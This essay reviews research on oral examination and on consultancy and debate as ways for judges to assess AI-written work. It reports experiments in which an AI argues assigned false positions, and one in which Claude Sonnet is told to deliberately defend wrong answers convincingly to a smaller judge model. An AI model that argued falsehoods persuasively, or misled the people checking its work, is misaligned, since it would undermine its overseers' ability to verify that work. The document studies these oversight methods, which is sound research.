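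If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these numbers mean that in a randomly chosen pair of students, the one with the higher oral score has the better grade average about 64% of the time, but the better code only about 48% of the time. In this course, then, comparing oral scores was about as useful as tossing a coin for judging which of two students had written the better program.

### Why good answers didn't go with good code

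The obvious explanation for the near-zero correlation between students' oral answers and their code is that students used AI. A student who barely understands operating systems can submit excellent code that Claude wrote, while a student who understands them well may write ordinary code by hand. Sarne and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but couldn't test it because they had no group of students working without AI. Code rated as looking machine-generated got higher quality scores, and the students who submitted it got slightly lower oral scores. But when the researchers held that rating constant, the correlation between answers and code stayed near zero. The rating may be a poor measure of who used AI, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

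Another reason may be that the examiner rewards students for explaining flaws in their code. If it notices a flaw, it can drop its planned question and ask about that instead. A student who explains exactly what goes wrong, and why, presumably earns a high mark for that answer, while the Code Reviewer takes points off for the same flaw.

The programs also varied too little in quality for the students' answers to predict it well. On the second exercise, three quarters of the code quality scores were 90 or above. On the automatic tests, 99.4% of programs scored at least 90, although the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. In the Finnish course, wrong answers were most common among students whose programs failed, and the Bar-Ilan course had few such programs. A class with more bad programs might well show a positive correlation.

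The code quality scores also contained a mistake. The staff had supplied a faulty file with the third exercise, and the Code Reviewer blamed the students for it in 148 of 216 reviews. The course gave each of those students 7 points back. Correcting the scores changes the correlation between answers and code from −0.073 to 0.002, so the mistake doesn't explain the result.

No human examiners graded the same students, so nobody knows whether humans would have given similar oral scores. The teaching assistants read samples and thought the scores were sound, but didn't measure how well they agreed. Students appealed only five oral scores, and the assistants upheld all five appeals.

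The correlation with grade average is therefore the main evidence that the oral score measures understanding, but it could also arise because the Grader rewards good writing and students who write well probably get better grades in many courses. On the third exercise, students who typed more got higher oral scores (a correlation of 0.373). When Sarne and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation with grade average fell from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains only a small part of it. They didn't adjust for how well the students wrote.

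Unlike in a viva, students also typed their answers, so they could revise an answer before sending it, and the Grader couldn't hear an accent or a shaking voice. This probably makes the test fairer, but spoken answers might have produced a different result.

In one anecdote, students' explanations were better than their work. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online discussion of assessment among about seventy computing educators in July 2026. One instructor had set an open-ended project for a systems programming course with 700 students and graded their written explanations and videos instead of their code. When she eventually looked at the code, it was poor and clearly didn't meet the specification, although in most of the videos the students had thought about what they were saying.

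### How repeatable one examination is

An examination can't predict much if a second one would give a different result. Sarne and colleagues had the Grader mark 50 transcripts five more times each, and its scores agreed almost perfectly (0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement). The Code Reviewer was even more consistent, at 0.999, but it also blamed students for the staff's mistake 148 times, so a very consistent grader can still be wrong.

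Examining the same student again gave much less consistent results. Students' oral scores on two different exercises, usually about three weeks apart, had a correlation of only 0.313. At that level, the second examination would rank two randomly chosen students in the same order as the first about 61% of the time. Human examiners don't seem to do much better. Sarne and colleagues cite an introductory course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral examinations, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.34. Some of the disagreement must come from students understanding one exercise better than another.

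This matters for the comparison with code quality, because noise in two measures hides any relation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of oral score × reliability of code score)

Reliability here means how closely a repeat of the measurement would agree with the original. If the disagreement between exercises is all noise, the oral score's reliability is 0.313 and the corrected code score's is 0.277, which is its correlation with the same student's code score on an earlier exercise. Even a perfect relation between answers and code would then appear as a correlation of only about 0.29. The interval for the corrected correlation goes up to 0.135, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.135 ÷ 0.29, or roughly 0.46. This upper limit is generous because not all the disagreement is noise. The best estimate is still zero, but the study does not rule out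 a moderate relation between good answers and good code.

Longer examinations would help. If each sitting has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k sittings:

reliability of k sittings = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.313, two sittings give a reliability of 0.48, and nine are needed to reach 0.8, a common standard for a dependable test. Nine sittings of 16 minutes take 144 minutes, which is within the usual length of a Cambridge viva. The calculation is rough because it treats one long examination like several short ones, but it suggests that examiners can't learn much about a designer from a few questions at the end of a presentation, which is all that some design reviews allow.

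Examiners can also make their results more consistent by asking everyone the same questions. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes this as a recurring finding about oral examinations in computing. But questions written for everyone can't address a flaw that exists in only one student's program.

### When graders disagree

Instructors of a New York University course on managing AI products noticed that many students who handed in good project analyses couldn't explain a single decision when questioned in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe replacing the final exam with an oral exam conducted by an AI. The AI examined 36 students in fall 2025 and 37 the following spring, first on their own projects and then on a case from the course.

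The AI had only a summary of each project, so it could ask why a student had chosen a particular measure of success but couldn't notice that two slides contradicted each other. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want to give future versions the students' slides and code, so that the AI can ask how a student checked the figure on a specific slide.

Three models from different companies then graded each transcript against five criteria. Grading independently at first, all three gave the same score only 29% of the time in the first group. Out of 20 points, Google's Gemini gave an average of 16.3 and Anthropic's Claude 13.0. Each model then read the others' scores and reasons and could change its own. Exact agreement rose from 29% to 74% in the first group and from 49% to 86% in the second.

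Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their scores because of evidence that other models cited from the transcripts, but acknowledge that the models may just have moved toward each other's scores. The instructor also graded the first group and gave scores closest to Gemini's. After reading the evidence behind the lower scores, the instructor accepted most of them. This wasn't a blind comparison, so it doesn't show which scores were right.

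Human examiners who can't confer may agree even less. Jacobsohn, Klock and colleagues (2006), in *Poor inter-rater reliability on mock anesthesia oral examinations*, had six experienced examiners separately grade videos of 25 trainee doctors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the examiners' agreement was 0.166 for the trainees' first examination and 0.275 for their second. Thesis examiners and review boards normally discuss their verdicts, which hides this kind of disagreement but doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate.

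### Substance and delivery

Examiners may also mistake a good speaker for someone who understands the subject. In the best test of this, *A surgery oral examination* (1995), eight actors memorized transcripts of real examinations and performed them on video. The researchers varied the actors' verbal style, dress and gender, as well as the content of their answers, and 140 American and Canadian surgeons graded the performances. Verbal style and dress affected the scores, as did content.

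However, delivery probably matters less than content. Rowland-Morin and Coe (1995) wrote in *Comparative Evaluation of Educational Methods in Surgical Resident Education* that their most comprehensive study had found that content influenced oral scores most and communication skills less. Jacobsohn and colleagues taught half of their trainees how to present themselves in an oral examination, and those trainees improved no more than the others. But the examiners agreed so little that the study could easily have missed a benefit.

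Other evidence suggests that delivery matters more. *Clinical communication skills compared with written and oral examination performance* reports on 403 students who took an oral examination about drug treatments. Their oral scores correlated at 0.49 with ratings of their communication, such as confidence and eye contact, but at only 0.19 with their written examination scores. This doesn't prove that good delivery misled the examiners, because faculty rated both knowledge and communication, and a good impression of one may have raised the rating of the other. Explaining a treatment clearly is also part of the job.

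The surgeons who graded the actors agreed on 86% of the good performances but only 67% of the poor ones, and the researchers concluded that it takes more than one examiner to confirm a poor performance. *Utility of an oral examination in a surgical clerkship* similarly reports that the examination identified the best students but couldn't separate average students from weak ones. This limitation matters for a design review because the reviewers mainly need to recognize weak work.

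Some examiners grade delivery deliberately. One of the five criteria at New York University was communication, including how well students structured their answers when challenged. A student there said the hard part was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. Talking for longer didn't seem to help, though, since the shortest examination in the first group, at nine minutes, earned the highest score, 19 out of 20.

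### Why this doesn't carry over to AI authors

Together, these studies support the narrow conclusion that an oral examination gives a noisy measure of how well a person understands the work and its subject. That measure is more useful to a university than to someone deciding whether to rely on the work.

None of these studies examined an AI author, but an AI's answers will probably be even less informative about its work. People usually have to study a program before they can explain it well, so a good explanation shows some effort. A language model can fluently explain almost any program in seconds, including one that it didn't write or that doesn't work. Oral scores at Bar-Ilan were informative because students differed so much in what they could explain. If an AI gives polished explanations of both its good and bad programs, an examiner learns very little from its oral score.

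Delivery is also a bigger problem with an AI. Examiners learn something when a student hesitates over a question, though less than they may think. An AI can make a false claim, such as that the camera turns right, as smoothly as a true one. If examiners reward verbal style in actors reciting a script, they will probably reward it in an AI too.

The link with grade average suggests that a student who explains one exercise well will do well in other courses, which is what a university wants to know. The owner of a codebase may already know from other tests that the AI is capable. The owner needs to know whether this codebase has a fault, and the link with grade average doesn't help with that either.

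An examiner of AI authors should also give the Grader the code, which the Bar-Ilan design withholds. Withholding it made sense there because Sarne and colleagues wanted to measure understanding separately from code quality. But a grader who sees only the transcript can't tell when an AI is wrong about which way the camera module counts.

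## Whether a judge who questions a single AI reaches the truth

An examiner who questions an AI might reach a better verdict on its work than one who doesn't, even if the AI's answers are weak evidence about the work. Consultancy experiments, in which a judge questions a single AI, come closest to testing this, although the judge usually knows less about the subject than the AI does.

### Why the AI argues for an assigned side

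A typical session has three rounds. In each, the AI makes a short argument and the judge can respond with questions, which the AI answers in the next round. At the end, the judge chooses between two answers. Experimenters often also ask for the judge's choice before the first round, because otherwise a judge who already knew the answer would make the questioning look useful.

The experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores about 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If the AI always argued for the right answer, that judge would get a perfect score.

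Consultancy is a harsh test. In one recent version, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the AI's instructions forbade it to concede. A real author may be honest, may be right about most of the work, and can admit a mistake when a question exposes it. Consultancy is therefore a better model of an author covering something up than of one who sincerely believes that the camera turns right.

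### What happened to human judges

In five experiments by Carro and colleagues, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research on them and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one side in consultancy and for both sides in debate. Participants made 507 judgments, 80 of them in consultancy and 92 in debates that ended with a question about the same claim.

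| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who were right before | 41 of 80 (51.25%) | 38 of 92 (41.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Judges who were right after | 39 of 80 (48.75%) | 53 of 92 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57%, then 73% | 58%, then 68% |

Consultancy changed many judges' minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it left judges much more confident. Judges in the debates rarely abandoned a right answer. Their improvement was statistically significant, though they started below chance and so had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

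It is also unclear who wrote the questions. Carro and colleagues write that participants were "exposed to" a session, which sounds like reading a finished transcript, but they ran consultancy on the same chat platform as their live group discussions, so participants may have asked questions themselves. If participants only read questions from other people or an AI, the result is weak evidence about what they could have learned by asking their own. Participants were also told not to consult any outside source, so they could not check a claim the way a design reviewer can, for example by opening the camera module after hearing that the camera turns right.

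Thesis examiners and review boards work in groups, so it matters whether several judges do better than one. Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of people who had read the same debate, in groups of three. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When judges discussed a debate with one another, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Nobody tried either arrangement with consultancy.

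Judges definitely could ask their own questions in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). It had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptics. The AI was GPT-4o, now an old model. Across 448 consultancy sessions, the judges' accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Across 448 debates, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Most of debate's advantage came from the judges with mainstream views. Among skeptics, the advantage was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

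Judges' confidence after consultancy was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes and is better when lower, was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate. A judge who always said they were 50% sure would have scored 0.25.

### If the author is usually right

Consultancy results differed greatly between sessions in which the AI was right and those in which it was wrong, which the average doesn't show. Rahman and colleagues report the two separately, and combining their figures gives the share of judges who agreed with the AI's side.

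| | Agreed before the session | Agreed after the session |
|---|---|---|
| The AI argued for the truth (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| The AI argued for a falsehood (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

Judges were 23 points more likely to agree with a true position than with a false one before the session, and 21 points more likely afterward. The sessions made judges more likely to agree with the AI by about the same amount whether or not it was right, and didn't make them any better at telling true positions from false ones.

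An honest and competent author would still have helped these judges. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and judges behave as they did here, then:

judge's accuracy after questioning = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

| How often the AI is right | Judge's accuracy after questioning | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

The judges were right about 61% of the time on their own, so questioning an AI that is right 90% of the time would improve their verdicts a lot. But they would do even better by accepting its answers without questioning it. Questioning is better than blind acceptance only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time.

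This calculation probably makes questioning look worse than it is, because people who knew that an AI was usually right would presumably trust it more. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since someone who accepts everything never catches a fault, and the owner of a spacecraft might tolerate several false alarms to catch one. Even so, the judges rejected only 37% of the false positions after the session, down from 61% before it.

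### When the judge is another AI

People are slow and expensive, so many researchers would like a weaker AI to do the judging. Carro and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote its own questions and had instructions to probe reasoning it thought was flawed. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy. In another version, they told it to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. The judge seems to have moved toward whatever the AI it questioned was arguing, as Rahman and colleagues' human judges did.

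Debate didn't reliably fix this. When no belief was assigned, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the large models tested, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Some small models seemed to respond more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 27% when it came second.

In some settings, an AI judge does better when the author defends its own answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose theory of random checks is described above, also report simulations in which one model answers an exam question and lists supporting claims. A second, usually smaller, model then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest part. The table counts the first answers that the judge accepted and the author never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam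 is harder.

| Exam | Author and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

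(A third pair made only eight mistakes on GPQA Diamond, too few to say much about.)

On the easier exam, Haiku's approval was strong evidence that an answer was right: 94% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 76% of all first answers. On the harder exam its approval was no evidence at all, since 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 19% of all first answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. A thesis examiner from another field would also have trouble checking difficult claims.

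These simulations don't isolate the effect of the questions. The judge could accept an answer without challenging anything, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this judge with one that only read the answer. Haiku may have been able to judge the easier answers correctly without the questions.

They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers deliberately. Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, though that figure rests on only seven cases. One likely reason is that the deliberate wrong answers covered every question, including easy ones, while honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the judge is likely to be wrong too. If so, questioning is more likely to miss honest mistakes than deliberate ones.

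### What a rival AI adds

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 had already suggested that debate works better than consultancy, at least when the judge can't see the evidence. According to Carro and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about a text they couldn't read, while the AIs or human experts arguing before them could. Debate beat consultancy, and many errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in a similar setting. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) used tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

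A design review is more like the last case, because the reviewers have the documents. But they lack time, and often expertise. A rival AI could help by finding which part of the design to question. It could connect the two camera modules, pass in the number 30, and tell the reviewer that the camera turned left. The reviewer could then check that one result instead of the whole design.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy with debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In consultancy, one model wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Nobody assigned the author a wrong answer to defend, so this is a fairer version of consultancy. In debate, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed.

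Adding the critic improved the judge's score on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. On those three pairs, the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions because the critic could point to something concrete, such as an input that made a program fail. When judges heard only the author's defense, they tended to agree with the author whether or not it was right.

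Debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's instructions. For one pair of Qwen models on programming problems, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate did about as well as before, but consultancy did better, so nearly half of the original advantage came from a prompt that lowered consultancy's scores. The researchers didn't repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also be too high.

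The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that failed to benefit, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%. The critic seems to have made it less thorough, much as the Genesis reviewers may have relaxed because they expected a centrifuge test.

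The author's replies hardly affected the judges' verdicts, which weakens the case for questioning authors. On the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full exchange. Judges did benefit from having a critic look for faults. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, so Elasky and colleagues left questions out of the main experiments. However, a short program contains nearly everything a judge needs to know about it, whereas a reader of a large design may have to ask what the author assumed.

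### A person or a rival AI as questioner

A critic has to be better than the judge at finding faults, and AI critics may be no better than people at finding some kinds. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares three AI coding agents with human reviewers of agent instruction files, the context files described earlier. The AI reviewers missed the great majority of the 1,912 concerns that the human reviewers had raised. They did best on concerns that they could check against facts, such as an outdated statement or a command that doesn't run, but found only about 5–7% of those. The best of them found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all.

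None of the three AI reviewers found even a tenth of the 111 concerns about consistency, the category closest to global flaws. Authors acted on 71% of the missed concerns with a recorded outcome, compared with 55% of the concerns the AI reviewers found, so the missed concerns weren't trivial. Measuring the AI reviewers against a list of what people noticed is somewhat unfair to them, because an AI that found a serious fault everyone else had overlooked would get no credit for it.

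This suggests that the rival AI should look for contradictions it can demonstrate, while a person asks whether the work meets anyone's needs. If the work is a design for an aircraft's camera, the AI can test which way the camera turns, but someone who knows the aircraft's missions has to ask whether it should face backward. Even a rival from a different company may share the author's mistakes, so its failure to find a contradiction isn't strong evidence that the design is sound.

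### From single claims to whole works

All of these verdicts were about small things: a factual claim, an exam question, a program for one problem. A rival AI that can spot a bad program may or may not be able to find a global flaw in a 300-page plan.

After some debates, Carro and colleagues also asked judges about a different claim on the same topic, which gives one measure of whether judges learn anything beyond the claim debated. Judges got 58% right, which was not significantly better than chance. The claims concerned separate facts about a technology rather than parts of one design, so this is only loosely comparable to judging a large artifact.

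A large work also needs more questions, and each one gives the examiner another chance to make a mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an examiner carries out each check correctly about 98% of the time and rejects the work after any failed check. If sound work must have at least an 80% chance of passing, their formula guarantees this for up to 11 checks. A codebase needs far more, so the examiner would need software to do most of the checking, or would have to recheck any failure before rejecting the work.

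*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes a case closer to that of someone questioning an AI about a large work. Over 25 sessions with one user, Claude wrote a 21,000-line program that recovers data formats from Apple software, along with all of its tests. In about a quarter of the instructions, the user asked Claude to explain something about the project. Leith checked Claude's statements against the code and other records.

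| What Claude was doing | Share of statements that were accurate |
|---|---|
| Reporting or verifying a fact | 94.3% |
| Explaining how an existing part works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposing a fix to the design | 79.4% |

Between a fifth and a quarter of Claude's responses contained at least one error, so an examiner should expect some false answers even about good code. If errors were independent, at least one of ten explanations of how parts of the program work would be false about 61% of the time.

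Claude's code was about as error-prone as its explanations. In 15 of the 105 cases where Claude wrote and tested code, the tests caught a real error before it saved the work, without anyone asking it a question. In three of those 15, the change was correct, but Claude had not updated the tests that depended on it, which is a small version of a global flaw.

Leith's evidence comes from one project with one user, who was directing the work rather than examining it. Leith measured whether the answers were true, but not whether the user could tell which were false or whether asking questions helped the user judge the program better.
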